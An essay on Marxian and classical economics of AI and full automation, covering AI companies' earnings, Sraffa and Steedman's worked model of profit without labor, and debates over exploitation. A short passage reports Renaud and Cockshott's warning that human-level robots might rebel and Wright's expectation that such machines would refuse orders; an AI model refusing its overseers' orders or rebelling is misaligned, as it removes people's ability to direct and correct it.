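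### Where AI companies' earnings come from

Marxians disagree about whether a technology company's income is profit or rent, and companies that develop AI models have so far earned little of either. OpenAI lost $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion in 2025, according to the accounts that capefearadvisors cites in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, and close to half of its $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. Anthropic did better in 2026, taking in $11.6 billion in the second quarter against compute costs of $5.6 billion (Tully 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). But according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), this was its only profitable quarter in seven, and compute and infrastructure made up more than half of its expenses in the first nine months of the year.

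Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It blamed $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, which cost much more than under its longer contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Much of what customers pay for AI is therefore income for the owners of data centers, and Anthropic has promised them and other suppliers about $895 billion more, mostly for compute and infrastructure.

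If AI earnings are transferred surplus value, an AI company is much like Cooper's robot sector. Timcke, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, treats a trained model as fixed capital, meaning equipment used repeatedly, and argues that labor costs are small next to spending on compute. If so, AI companies could earn an average profit only by drawing on surplus value from more labor-intensive industries. Timcke doubts that they will earn even that, because competition pushes prices toward the low cost of running a model that was expensive to train. Anthropic's figures weaken this doubt, since its revenue grew by 1,127% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while its spending on compute and other AI infrastructure grew by 382%.

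Others see these profits as rent, an income that comes from controlling something competitors can't get or copy. Rotta and Teixeira (2018), in *The Commodification of Knowledge and Information*, start from Marx's remark that a machine's value depends on the labor needed to reproduce it now, not the labor originally spent building it. Copying software takes almost no labor, so they conclude that software has no value and that its owners receive "knowledge-rents" paid out of surplus value from elsewhere. Their opponents divide the original labor among the copies. If the program that took 10,000 hours to write has a million copies, they count 36 seconds of labor in each, while Rotta and Teixeira would count none. Roberts (2019), in *Intangible, but not immaterial*, also rejects Rotta and Teixeira's view, arguing that Marx's law of value applies fully to knowledge.

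Economists outside the Marxian tradition can reach a similar view of AI income. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models the lasting surplus as a rent on trained models and brands, because anyone can rent similar chips and competition will drive down the return on them. The paper assumes this rent will appear in the future, since the leading AI companies were still losing money. So far, computers have been the scarce input. Anthropic had to pay a premium for them, which suggests that data center owners currently have at least as much power to charge above cost as AI developers do. That could change as companies build more data centers.

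Norris and Espinosa, in *A Marxian Political Economy of Big Tech and AI*, think that calling Big Tech's profits rent hides the people who do the work. They argue that Marx's theory of rent concerns things nobody produced, such as land, whereas people built and maintain the whole technical infrastructure. They trace Big Tech's surplus profits to its workers around the world, including programmers, warehouse staff, delivery drivers and the data workers who label material for AI systems. They also find that the technology industry had a lower organic composition than manufacturing, but that comparison leaves out the recent spending on AI, so it is weak evidence about a company that spends more than half its budget on compute.

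Profit rates could help to separate these accounts. If AI profits are transferred surplus value, their rate should settle near the economy-wide average. If they are rent, it should stay above average for as long as rivals can't match the model, then drop quickly once a comparable model is available for free. A few years of high profits would not be enough to distinguish the two, because the first owners of any new technology earn extra profit for a while.

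Testing Norris and Espinosa's account requires counting hours of work. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees who each work 2,000 hours a year, and an average hour of work adds $100 of new value. Together they create at most $1 billion, so if the company made a profit of $10 billion, at least $9 billion of it would have to come from somewhere else. If 500,000 data workers worked the same hours, and each hour also counted at $100, they would create another $100 billion, more than enough to explain the profit. But Timcke cites Kenyan data workers who earn $1 to $2 an hour, and Marxians disagree about whether an hour of such work creates as much value as an hour in a rich country. Marx also counted an hour of skilled work as several hours of simple work, so a large enough multiplier for the company's engineers could explain almost any profit without the data workers.

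## Can an economy with no workers at all make a profit?

In all the Marxian accounts of AI profits, those profits come from people who still work somewhere. If nobody works, profit has no source in these accounts. Mandel and Morris-Suzuki both concluded that capitalism could not survive full automation. Economists in the classical tradition had answered this argument long before either wrote. If machines produce more goods than they use up, their owners have a physical surplus, and competition can spread it among them at an equal rate of profit, just as it does when people work.

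### Dmitriev and the line from Ricardo to Sraffa

The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev (1868–1913) published a mathematical study of Ricardo's theory of value in 1898 and included it in his *Economic Essays* of 1904. The study includes a thought experiment about production by machines alone. According to Mori (2010), in *Charasoff and Dmitriev*, Dmitriev concluded that profit could exist in an economy with no labor input.

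This is surprising, because Dmitriev's usual method built prices up from wages. He treated the price of a good as the wages paid at every stage of its production, plus profit on each payment for as long as the owner had to wait for the sale. For example, suppose workers earn one unit of corn per unit of labor. Growing a unit of corn takes 0.4 units of labor this year, with tools that took 0.32 units of labor last year. The owner needs one year's profit on this year's wages and two years' profit on last year's, so

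1 = 0.4(1 + *r*) + 0.32(1 + *r*)²

which gives a rate of profit, *r*, of 25%. The equation contains no prices, because the product and the wage are both corn. Ricardo had suggested that the industries supplying workers' needs determine the general rate of profit, and Dmitriev was the first to express this formally.

The method works only if every chain of production begins with people working without tools or materials that someone else made. In an economy of machines, no stage involves wages, so the right-hand side of the equation would be empty. Dmitriev had to drop his usual assumption for the machine example.

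The Berlin statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz used Dmitriev's equations in 1907 to show that Marx had calculated prices of production incorrectly. Sraffa read Bortkiewicz in 1943 and probably first heard of Dmitriev through him, according to Gehrke and Kurz (2006) in *Sraffa on von Bortkiewicz*. Sraffa had been working on his own equations since 1927. Klyukin (2007), in *Revision of the Neo-Ricardian Theory of Value and Distribution*, argues that Russian economists, including Dmitriev and Bortkiewicz, anticipated much of what Sraffa published in 1960.

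Sraffa agreed with Marx, against Bortkiewicz, that production is circular. People make tools with other tools, so tracing a product back through time never leads to a stage of pure labor. This matters for automation because it limits the rate of profit. In the corn example, paying workers a hundredth as much would raise the rate to about 1,600%, and still lower wages would raise it without limit. But if growing a unit of corn also uses up half a unit of corn, the rate can't exceed 100%, even at a wage of zero.

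### Sraffa's price system

Sraffa wrote one equation for each industry. The cost of the goods the industry uses up, multiplied by 1 + *r*, plus its wages, must equal the price of its output. The rate of profit, *r*, is the same in every equation, as prices of production require.

An economy with three goods has three such equations. If all prices are measured in one of the goods, there are four unknowns: the other two prices, the wage and the rate of profit. Something outside the equations, such as bargaining or custom, has to set the wage. The equations then determine the prices and the rate of profit.

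Without any labor, the wage drops out, leaving three equations and three unknowns. The methods of production alone then determine the rate of profit, and bargaining over wages could no longer affect it.

### Steedman's example

In his 1985 reply to Morris-Suzuki, Steedman applied Sraffa's method to her argument that companies could keep earning profits in automated manufacturing by employing people to write software. Morris-Suzuki herself expected companies to automate software in turn, so she saw this as only a temporary reprieve. His example has three industries, and only the software industry employs anyone:

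| Industry | Software used | Hardware used | Labor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 1 | *L* | 5 software |
| Hardware | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 hardware |
| Consumption | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 consumption good |

Each year, the three industries together use up 5 units of software and 8 of hardware, exactly as much as they make, and the economy has one consumption good left over. For simplicity, software and hardware last only one year, and owners pay wages at the end of the year.

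Let *p*ₛ and *p*ₕ be the prices of software and hardware in units of the consumption good, *w* the wage for a unit of labor, and *R* = 1 + *r*. The price equations are:

(*p*ₛ + *p*ₕ)*R* + *wL* = 5*p*ₛ

(3*p*ₛ + 5*p*ₕ)*R* = 8*p*ₕ

(*p*ₛ + 2*p*ₕ)*R* = 1

The second and third equations give both prices in terms of *R*:

*p*ₕ = 3/(8 + *R*)

*p*ₛ = (8 − 5*R*)/[*R*(8 + *R*)]

Putting these into the first equation leaves a single relation between wages and the rate of profit:

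*wL* = (2*R*² − 33*R* + 40)/[*R*(8 + *R*)]

Suppose first that software takes one unit of labor and the wage is half a consumption good. Then *wL* = 0.5, and the relation becomes 1.5*R*² − 37*R* + 40 = 0. Of its two solutions, only *R* = 1.1331 gives positive prices, so the rate of profit is 13.31%. Software costs 0.226 and hardware 0.328. As a check, the year's 5 units of software and 8 of hardware cost 3.76 consumption goods, and the owners get half a consumption good, which is 13.3% of that cost.

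Now suppose that software needs no labor, so *L* = 0. The relation becomes 2*R*² − 33*R* + 40 = 0, which gives *R* = (33 − √769)/4 = 1.3173, a profit rate of 31.73%. Software now costs 0.115 and hardware 0.322, so a year's machines cost 3.15 consumption goods. The owners get the whole consumption good as profit, a return of 1/3.15, or 31.7%.

The wage and the amount of labor appear in the relation only as their product, the total wage bill *wL*. An owner who paid the worker nothing would therefore face the same equations, and have the same prices and profits, as an owner who replaced the worker with a machine that costs nothing extra to run. In Marx's theory, however, the unpaid worker produces a full unit of surplus value and the machine produces none.

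Cutting jobs therefore raises profit only if it cuts the wage bill. If the remaining programmers were so hard to replace that they could keep their total pay at half a consumption good, the rate of profit would stay at 13.31% until the last one left, then jump to 31.73%.

### What happens to labor values

Labor values are found in a similar way, by adding the labor in the inputs to the labor done this year. Let *λ*ₛ, *λ*ₕ and *λ*꜀ be the labor values of software, hardware and the consumption good:

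5*λ*ₛ = *λ*ₛ + *λ*ₕ + *L*

8*λ*ₕ = 3*λ*ₛ + 5*λ*ₕ

*λ*꜀ = *λ*ₛ + 2*λ*ₕ

Software and hardware have the same labor value according to the second equation, and that value is *L*/3 according to the first. The consumption good has a labor value of *L*. The hardware industry employs nobody, but its output has value because its inputs contain the programmers' work.

The 13 units of software and hardware used up each year are the constant capital, and they contain 13*L*/3 units of labor. The workers add *L*, and their wages buy 0.5*L* consumption goods, which contain 0.5*L*² units of labor. Surplus value is therefore *L*(1 − 0.5*L*). Since the owners pay wages only at the end of the year, the capital they advance is just the constant capital, and the rate of profit in labor values is

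*L*(1 − 0.5*L*) ÷ (13*L*/3) = 3(1 − 0.5*L*)/13

| Labor, *L* | Labor value of the machines used up | Surplus value | Rate of profit in labor values | Rate of profit in prices | Owners' income (consumption goods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.33 | 0.5 | 11.5% | 13.3% | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.17 | 0.375 | 17.3% | 21.7% | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.095 | 21.9% | 29.6% | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.043 | 0.00995 | 23.0% | 31.5% | 0.995 |
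| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ÷ 0 | 31.7% | 1 |

As automation advances, surplus value falls toward zero, but the rate of profit in labor values rises toward 3/13, or 23.1%. As on the corn farm, the value of what production uses up also shrinks toward zero. With no workers left, the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

Even just before that point, the two rates differ by almost nine percentage points. Software and hardware have the same labor value, each a third that of a consumption good. But the price of hardware is almost three times that of software, because making hardware ties up more capital per unit. The year's machines are worth 4.33 consumption goods by labor value but only 3.15 by price.

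A Marxian could not simply take the last value before zero, 23.1%, as the rate of profit under full automation, because that number depends on where the last person worked. If the last worker had been in the hardware industry, hardware would contain four times as much labor as software, and the rate in labor values would approach 9/37, or 24.3%. If the last worker had made consumption goods, perhaps as a cook, the machines would contain no labor at all, but surplus value would still be positive, so the rate would be infinite. In all three cases the rate in prices ends up at 31.73%.

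The cook's case also shows that even near-total automation can make the rate of profit independent of wages. Software and hardware would need neither workers nor anything workers consume, so the first two price equations would fix the rate of profit at 31.73% whatever the cook earned. Dmitriev had considered an economy like this, in which one group of industries does not use the goods that workers live on. A higher wage for the cook would still leave the owners with less to eat. If the cook earned half a consumption good, the owners would get only the other half, but machines would also cost half as much, so the rate of profit would not change.

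### Does profit have to vanish?

The usual argument, which Milanovic also sets out, is that a tiny wage bill can produce only a tiny surplus value and therefore only a tiny rate of profit. Steedman's example supports the first step but not the second. A tiny surplus value means a tiny rate of profit only if the machines keep their labor value, as the old capital does in Song's model.

The example contradicts the stronger claim that owners' income must disappear along with surplus value. Their income doubles from half a consumption good to a whole one because they no longer pay wages. This increase does not depend on how anyone counts hours of work. It also fits Okishio's theorem, since dropping the programmer lowers the cost of software at existing prices.

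Marxian economists could cite a theorem that the rate of profit is positive if and only if workers perform surplus labor. Michio Morishima, Francis Seton and Okishio made it famous in the 1960s as the Fundamental Marxian Theorem, but Mori credits the Russian mathematician Georg von Charasoff with the argument in 1910 and finds it already implicit in Dmitriev. Charasoff assumed that every industry employs people. The theorem holds under a weaker assumption, but it still requires labor to enter production somewhere. Mori notes that Dmitriev's own example of profit without labor invalidates the theorem.

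Steedman turned Mandel's phrase against him, concluding that full automation reveals the "inner limit" of the labor theory of value. His conclusion is sound if the theory is meant to explain profits in any economy that competing private owners could run, but weaker as a judgment of the theory's use today, when production everywhere still needs people. Renaud and Cockshott (2016), in *Humans, Robots and Values*, defend the theory for existing economies, citing studies of many countries in which the labor needed to make each industry's output accounts for about 95% of the variation in its price. Yet they agree that robots able to do any human job would make profit possible without workers, and that labor would then stop regulating prices.

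Kliman's reading of Marx avoids the 0 ÷ 0 because it values machines at what their owners paid for them. Suppose the machines contain 100 hours of past work on the day the last programmer leaves. Nobody adds new hours, so the next year's output also contains 100 hours, and profit measured in hours is zero. If those hours are divided between the goods in proportion to Steedman's prices, the consumption good that the owners eat contains 24 of them and the next set of machines contains 76. After ten years the machines contain about 6 hours. Profit in hours has been zero every year, but the owners have eaten ten consumption goods and still have as many machines as they started with.

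Kliman's method therefore supports the claim that profit ends when labor does, as long as profit means a gain measured in labor hours. It can't show that the owners would be worse off or have any reason to stop producing. If the money price of each good fell by 24% a year along with its labor content, the owners would record no profit but would still own the same machines and receive the same goods.

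Some Marxists accept Steedman's arithmetic but dispute that the economy it describes is still capitalist. On an economists' mailing list, Arthur (1998) wrote that "the numbers are fine" but called the owners' return a "quasi-rent", because they exploit nobody to get it. Both sides agree on who gets the consumption good.

### The fastest the machines can multiply

The rate of 31.73% is also the fastest rate at which the economy could keep growing. In Steedman's example the owners consume the whole surplus every year, so the economy stays the same size. If they consumed nothing and used all the software and hardware to make more of both, the stock of machines would grow by 31.73% a year.

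Suppose that for every 100 runs of the software process there are 93.2 runs of the hardware process. They use up about 380 units of software and 566 of hardware, and produce 500 and 746. Each output is 1.3173 times the corresponding input, so the owners can run both processes on a 31.73% larger scale the next year. In other proportions, one good runs short. With equal numbers of runs, for instance, hardware grows by a third but software by only a quarter, and the shortage of software limits the next year's production.

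No mix of the two processes can increase both software and hardware by more than 31.73%. At Steedman's prices, a run of either process turns machines worth one consumption good into machines worth 1.3173, so any mix raises the total price of the machines by exactly 31.73%. If the quantities of software and hardware both grew by more than that, their total price would too, which is impossible.

The mathematician John von Neumann proved a general version of this result in a paper that appeared in English in 1945. In his model, an economy expands in fixed proportions and owners reinvest everything. The growth rate then equals the rate of profit, and there is a set of prices at which every process in use earns that rate. The model treats workers only as an input produced from food, clothing and other necessities. As Renaud and Cockshott point out, the same equations can describe an economy in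 which robots do the labor, since robots too need only materials and upkeep.

Charasoff had reached the equality of growth and profit in 1910 by tracing production backward. He took some goods, listed the inputs needed to make them, then the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on. These are the first steps for 100 units of Steedman's software, with no labor:

| Steps back | Software | Hardware | Hardware per unit of software |
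|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 16.5 | 1.435 |
| 3 | 8.49 | 12.61 | 1.486 |
| 4 | 6.43 | 9.58 | 1.491 |
| 5 | 4.88 | 7.27 | 1.491 |

The mix and the rate at which the amounts shrink both settle quickly. Between the fourth and fifth steps, both amounts fall by a factor of about 1.317. Read forward in time, the list describes a stock of machines growing by 31.7% a year. Charasoff showed that the same mix and rate appear whatever goods the list begins with. The list contains no workers at any step, and the rate of profit does not depend on them.

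At 31.73% a year, the stock of machines would double in about two and a half years and grow almost a thousandfold in 25 years. These figures are calculated from invented inputs and outputs, so they are not predictions about real robots. Renaud and Cockshott describe the extreme case, in which robots make robots for firms that have no human customers, as a *reductio ad absurdum* of capitalism. Such an economy would keep expanding until it reached the physical limits of the Earth. The Russian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky had argued much earlier that industry could keep growing by making machines for itself, with little consumer demand.

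Owners could also reinvest only part of their profits. In steady growth, the growth rate is the rate of profit times the share of profit reinvested. If Steedman's owners consumed half of their profits, the economy would grow by about 15.9% a year. If they spent all their profits on luxuries, it would be what Renaud and Cockshott call a non-growing rentier capitalism, which is the case in Steedman's table.

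A standard argument for low returns under automation fails in an economy with no workers. Renaud and Cockshott note that Marxian and neoclassical theory both predict a low rate of return when there is a lot of capital per worker, and they point to Japan, where robots were common and the return on capital had become very low. But both predictions depend on every industry still needing people. New machines earn less and less when there are too few people to work with them, which isn't a problem if the machines don't need anyone.

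### What the example assumes

Steedman said that his simplifications make no difference to the conclusion, and this holds for the timing of wages. If owners paid the programmer at the start of the year, the rate of profit with one unit of labor would be 11.6% instead of 13.31%, but the rate without labor would still be 31.73%.

The example depends more on the assumption that separate private owners buy and sell machines and can move between industries. If one person or a government owned everything, the economy would still produce a surplus, but it would need neither prices nor a rate of profit. Competition does not remove the profit, because owners always have a better option than selling machines at a low price. An owner offered a price for hardware that would yield only a 10% profit could instead keep the hardware and use it to make more machines at a profit of 31.73%.

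Steedman also treats software as something that production uses up, like fuel, although people can copy it at almost no cost. If software were free, hardware would be the only cost of making more hardware. Five units of hardware would produce eight, and the rate of profit would rise to 60%. Companies might earn nothing from selling software, while the owners of computers and factories earned more.

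The most important assumption is that the machines more than reproduce themselves. Steedman's hardware process uses 5 units of hardware and 3 of software, and each unit of software takes a quarter of a unit of hardware to make. Making 8 units of hardware therefore uses up 5.75 units in total. If the process produced only 5.75 units, there would be no surplus, and the rate of profit would be zero. If it produced 5.5, the stock of machines would shrink by almost 4% a year even if the owners consumed nothing. An economy with no workers can therefore make a profit only if its machines can mine, build, power and repair enough to replace themselves and leave a surplus, without human help.

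Finally, nothing in the example is scarce except machines. Real machines need energy, minerals and places to stand. Suppose the best sites have cheap power, and hardware plants built on worse sites have to spend more of their output on generating it. As the economy expands, owners have to use worse and worse sites:

| Net hardware output per run on the worst site in use | Rate of profit |
|---|---|
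| 8 | 31.7% |
| 7 | 18.1% |
| 6 | 3.7% |
| 5.75 | 0% |

The rate of profit falls for everyone, because the owners of better sites can charge the difference in output as rent. When the worst plant in use makes 6 units of hardware per run, the landlord of a site that allows 8 can charge 2. Ricardo expected farming to develop this way as a growing population pushed it onto poorer land. In Steedman's economy, expansion would stop when the worst plant made only enough hardware to replace its own machines. Profit would then be zero, as Marx's theory seems to imply, but the reason would be a shortage of good sites, and the landlords would collect the surplus.

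## Does human labor differ from the work of machines?

In Steedman's economy without workers, the owners get a consumption good every year that nobody worked to make. Some Marxists accept his calculation but still hold that human labor does something no machine can do. Some of them cite human inventiveness, and others cite the fact that people sell their work for a wage.

### The taxi driver in a box

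Ian Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, adapts Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, in which a judge who can't see the machine has to tell it from a person. A taxi driver sits in a closed box, and passengers talk to the driver and pay by card. The company then replaces the driver with a robot that costs as much to build and maintain as the driver earned. Suppose the taxi takes in $200 a day, fuel and wear cost $80, and the driver earned $100. The company makes $20 a day both before and after the switch, so the robot seems to produce a profit just as the driver did.

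Wright rejects nine common Marxist replies. One is that workers can strike, but machine breakdowns also stop profit. Another is that people build the machines, but they have always used older machines to do it. A third is that value is a relation between people, which only repeats the claim that the test calls into question.

Wright himself argues that Marx's theory explains changes in profit rather than its level. People can raise profit by working harder or by finding better ways to work, while machines only repeat what they were built to do. Suppose one taxi company uses robots and a rival keeps its human drivers. When customers start wanting restaurant meals delivered, the human drivers notice and begin carrying food between passengers. The robots don't, so the rival earns more profit. Wright concludes that people have "universal causal powers", while each machine has only particular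 ones.

Wright concedes that this defense holds only for machines that can't adapt. He expects future machines to spot new markets and produce surplus value for a time, and he sees no technical reason they couldn't eventually match people. The exception for adaptive machines applies more widely in 2026 than it did in 2021, because the AI-accelerated progress that Anthropic expects would come from machines that find better ways to work.

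If Wright is right that only people can innovate, an economy without people would stop improving, but its owners could still earn profits. In Steedman's example, nobody invents anything, and the rate of profit stays at 31.73% year after year.

### Value as a social relation

Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that Wright had misread Marx, and that profit in Marx's theory comes from wage labor, not human creativity. For example, Albert Einstein worked out special relativity in his spare time while employed at a patent office. The theory transformed industry, but only his office work counted as a source of profit in Marx's sense. A slave may be as inventive as anyone and still produces no surplus value. In this account, profit arises because owners control the means of production, so people without any have to sell their ability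 to work, and the owners keep whatever the workers produce beyond their wages.

Ross also argues that competition would wipe out any profit from robots. He imagines a robot that works ten hours a day, spending four on maintaining and reproducing itself and six on making a widget. Because the widget costs the robot's owner nothing, Ross expects its price to fall to zero. But the owner, like Steedman's owners, could do better by using those six hours to build more robots. If four hours a day yield one replacement over the robot's lifetime, the other six could yield one and a half more robots. Widgets would therefore become scarcer until a robot's lifetime output of them was worth about one and a half robots. Their price would reach zero only when nobody wanted more widgets or more robots.

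Ross's main point does not depend on that example. Other Marxists also treat value as existing only under certain social arrangements. The historian Moishe Postone argued that value is a form of wealth specific to capitalism, and that the gap between it and material wealth widens as technology advances. Cooper, on heteconomist, concludes that a fully mechanized economy would have a physical surplus but no value, so it would not be capitalism. People might still have to work to get what they need, perhaps under orders, or they might receive the machines' output for free.

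In *The Value Theory of Labour*, Elson describes a distinction that the American Marxist Paul Sweezy introduced between the quantitative problem of explaining the ratios in which goods exchange and the qualitative problem of explaining the social relations behind the exchange. Cooper's conclusion answers the qualitative problem, so it depends on how value is defined and does not predict profits. If value means human labor that owners hire in order to sell its product, then an economy without hired labor has no value by definition, whatever we discover about robots.

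The definition alone does not determine what the owners would receive. Roman landowners who lived off the work of slaves were not capitalists in this sense, but they were rich. Cooper also claims that the absence of surplus value would make the system unviable for capitalists. This prediction needs another premise, that owners will run their machines only if they gain hours of labor by doing so. Steedman's owners gain no hours but still have a reason to run their machines.

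The classification still reflects a real change, because without hired labor there are no wages to bargain over, no strikes and no unemployment in the usual sense. But who owns the machines matters more than whether the result is called capitalism.

### Carbon and silicon

Critics of Marx often object that his theory treats human workers and machines differently without explaining why. Interweave Consulting's blog post *Capitalism was always 'fully automated'* (2025) calls this an "implicit vitalism", an unstated belief that living things have a special power to create value. The post argues that to an employer, a worker is simply a highly adaptable machine that maintains itself.

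The objection is fair against anyone who thinks human biology creates profit, but it doesn't apply to Ross, whose argument relies on the wage contract. The post ends up close to his view, holding that any agent that sells its labor power to support itself under capitalism produces surplus value, whether its body is biological or silicon.

In the taxi example, if the company owns the robot, the $100 a day it spends on the robot is constant capital, and the robot adds no surplus value. Suppose instead that the robot is legally independent, hires itself out for $100 a day and pays for its own repairs. It drives the same routes and the company still makes $20, but the $100 is now variable capital and the $20 is surplus value. Marx's theory therefore distinguishes those who sell their labor from those whom someone else owns, and on Ross's reading a human slave belongs in the same category as the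 company's robot.

Marx distinguished the worst architect from the best bee by the architect's ability to plan. Renaud and Cockshott answer that animals plan too. Experimenters have found that spiders work out a route to their prey, and a troop of baboons in Abyssinia once closed a mountain pass by rolling stones down on hunters. Renaud and Cockshott argue that humans differ from other animals in combining hands, language and the ability to understand other minds. This combination lets people do almost any job, whereas a horse can only pull, which is why steam engines replaced horses but not people.

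That difference could disappear as machines improve. Renaud and Cockshott noted in 2016 that their university's cloth-folding robot weighed a ton and stood on a reinforced floor. They also noted that computers could already take on any information-processing task. They warned that a robot able to do every human job might need an inner life as complex as ours, and might then rebel. Wright likewise expects that machines equal to people would probably refuse orders.

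### Why labor and not oil?

Marx argued that goods which exchange for each other must have something in common, and that this can only be labor. In *Abstract Labor*, the economist Fred Moseley discusses several writers who reject this step, including Tony Smith, Christopher Arthur and Geert Reuten. One of their objections is that Marx gave no adequate reason for choosing labor over other things goods have in common.

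Renaud and Cockshott consider what happens if oil replaces labor as the source of value. The value of a television would be all the oil that goes into its plastic parts, manufacture and transport. Making a barrel of oil takes less than a barrel, perhaps a third of one, so oil would seem to create more value than goes into making it, just as workers do in Marx's theory. The same argument works for steel, electricity or anything else that all production uses directly or indirectly.

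Defenders of the labor theory of value prefer labor because it predicts actual prices much better than oil, steel or energy does. One explanation comes from the mathematicians Emmanuel Farjoun and Moshé Machover. A firm can't survive for long if its product sells for less than all the wages paid along the supply chain, so few products do. Suppose that at most 5% of them do and that the ratio of price to labor content follows a bell curve. If wages are half of national income, the average product sells for twice the wages behind it, and the standard deviation of the ratio can be at most about 30% of its average.

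Automation weakens this limit. If wages were only 5% of national income, the average product would sell for 20 times the wages that went into it, and the standard deviation of that ratio could be as high as 58% of the average. Labor content would then be a much poorer guide to prices, even while some people still worked.

A computer simulation suggests another reason why prices follow labor. *Computational Methods and Classical-Marxian Economics* (Cogliano, Veneziani and Yoshihara, 2021) describes a 2008 model by Wright in which independent producers make goods using only their own labor. They trade at random prices and switch to making a different good when they can't get enough of what they want to consume. Average prices eventually correlate with labor values, and the correlation is close to 1 in a version with three goods.

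The model contains no machines, so it can't show that labor governs prices better than other inputs do. It does show why workers' ability to change jobs matters. If a product's price is too low to pay workers adequately for their hours, some leave the trade and the price rises. If robots could move between trades as easily, prices would probably become more proportional to the robot hours in each good.

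### Exploited software

Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis in 1981, and John Roemer in 1982, turned the point about oil into the generalized commodity exploitation theorem. In Marxian economics, workers are exploited if the goods they buy with an hour's wages take less than an hour of labor to produce. The theorem applies the same test to goods. Software, for example, is "exploited" if making one unit of it takes less than one unit of software, including the software used to produce the other inputs.

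Steedman's recipes pass this test. Making 8 units of hardware uses 3 units of software and 5 of hardware. If each unit of hardware contains *h* units of software, then 8*h* = 3 + 5*h*, so *h* = 1. Making 5 units of software uses 1 unit of software and 1 of hardware, which together contain 2 units of software. Each unit of software therefore takes 0.4 units of software to make, and the other 0.6 looks like surplus value.

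With a programmer in the economy, the count has to include the goods that the wage buys. A consumption good takes one unit of software and 2 of hardware, so it contains 3 units of software. Suppose making 5 units of software takes one unit of labor and the wage is half a consumption good, which contains 1.5 units of software. The total for 5 units of software is then 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, or 0.7 each. The table shows the result at different wages.

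| Wage (consumption goods) | Labor needed to produce the wage | Software needed per unit of software | Hardware needed per unit of hardware | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 13.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.12 | 1.08 | −4.4% |
| No worker | None | 0.40 | 0.72 | 31.7% |

The three measures reach 1 at the same wage, where profit falls to zero. Yoshihara and Veneziani (2011), in *Exploitation of Labour and Exploitation of Commodities*, state the theorem that positive profit, exploited labor and an exploited commodity always occur together, whichever commodity one picks. They conclude that each is a different way of measuring whether the economy produces more than it uses up.

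This weakens the Fundamental Marxian Theorem as evidence that labor is the source of profit, because the same mathematics links profit to surplus software. In the last row of the table, software and hardware are still "exploited" although nobody works.

### What the Marxian replies establish

One reply is that software has no interests. It does not eat less when its owner takes the other 0.6, and it earns no wage, belongs to no class and can't object. This is a good moral and political reason to care about the exploitation of workers and not of software, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. It also wouldn't apply to a future machine that had interests of its own.

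Basu (2023), in *Exploitation of Labor or Exploitation of Commodities?*, argues that the theorem confuses labor with labor power (the ability to work) and labor power with other commodities. An employer pays for a day of someone's ability to work, but how much work gets done depends on supervision, effort and resistance. Renaud and Cockshott doubt that this gap is unique to people. They trace the distinction between power and work to James Watt, who measured what horses could do so that he could rent out steam engines to replace them. A company that rents a computer by the hour also buys a capacity and may use it well or badly. Unlike a worker, however, a computer never bargains over how hard it will run. Basu's distinction therefore marks a real difference in the workplace, but it does not show that a surplus depends on that difference.

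Yoshihara and Veneziani preserve the special role of labor by changing the definition of exploitation. They count someone as exploited if their share of all the labor done exceeds their share of national income. When profit is zero, all income is wages, so each person's share of income matches their share of labor and nobody is exploited. The same test fails for goods because it finds exploitation even when profit is zero. If two owners supply different amounts of seed in an economy with no profit, neither receives any income beyond getting the seed back, so the test counts both as seed-exploited.

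Their definition can be applied to data. Girardi, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Exploitation*, estimate that slightly more than 75% of the US population was exploited in this sense throughout 1975–2022. Inequality in exploitation, measured by the Gini index, rose by about 22% over the period, compared with 1.6% for total income inequality.

However, the definition gives strange results as automation advances. When Steedman's last programmer does all the work for half the income, the programmer is exploited, but an unemployed neighbor with no income is not, because the neighbor contributes no labor. Once the programmer leaves too, nobody contributes any labor, so nobody is exploited, even if the owners take all the income and everyone else goes hungry.

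### Exploitation as unequal ownership

Another of Wright's critics, Gil Schaeffer, thought the question about human creativity was, as Ross quotes him, "who controls and directs that creativity and for what purposes", rather than whether machines lack it. Roemer had already built a theory around ownership. In *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?* (1985), he proposed to redefine exploitation as "the distributional consequences of an unjust inequality in the distribution of productive assets". By his test, a group is exploited if leaving with an equal share per person of society's productive property would make it better off and everyone else worse off.

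This test can identify exploitation even in an economy where nobody works. Suppose 100 people live in Steedman's economy scaled up 100 times, and ten of them own all the machines. The ten receive 100 consumption goods a year and the other 90 people receive none. If the 90 withdrew and took nine-tenths of the machines, they could produce 90 goods a year, and the ten would receive only 10. By this test, the 90 are exploited.

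The test does not settle whether the inequality is unjust, the question Roemer wanted Marxists to treat as central. Owners might have stolen the machines, inherited them or built them from their own savings, and people disagree about which of these would justify keeping all the output. Schweickart (1993), in *A Democratic Theory of Economic Exploitation Dialectically Developed*, reports that Roemer defended the new definition as faithful to Marx's moral intuitions, applicable to more situations and open to fewer counterexamples.

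Roemer also showed how class can follow from wealth alone. Chinnock, Veneziani and Yoshihara (2024), in *Axiomatic Marxian Exploitation Theory*, set out the proof for a competitive economy in which everyone can work the same hours. Suppose one person's full-time work requires $50,000 of equipment. Someone with $200,000 has enough for four people, so they have to hire three others to use all of it. Someone with exactly $50,000 works for themselves. Someone with $10,000 can work for themselves a fifth of the time and sells the rest of their labor, and someone with nothing has to sell all of it.

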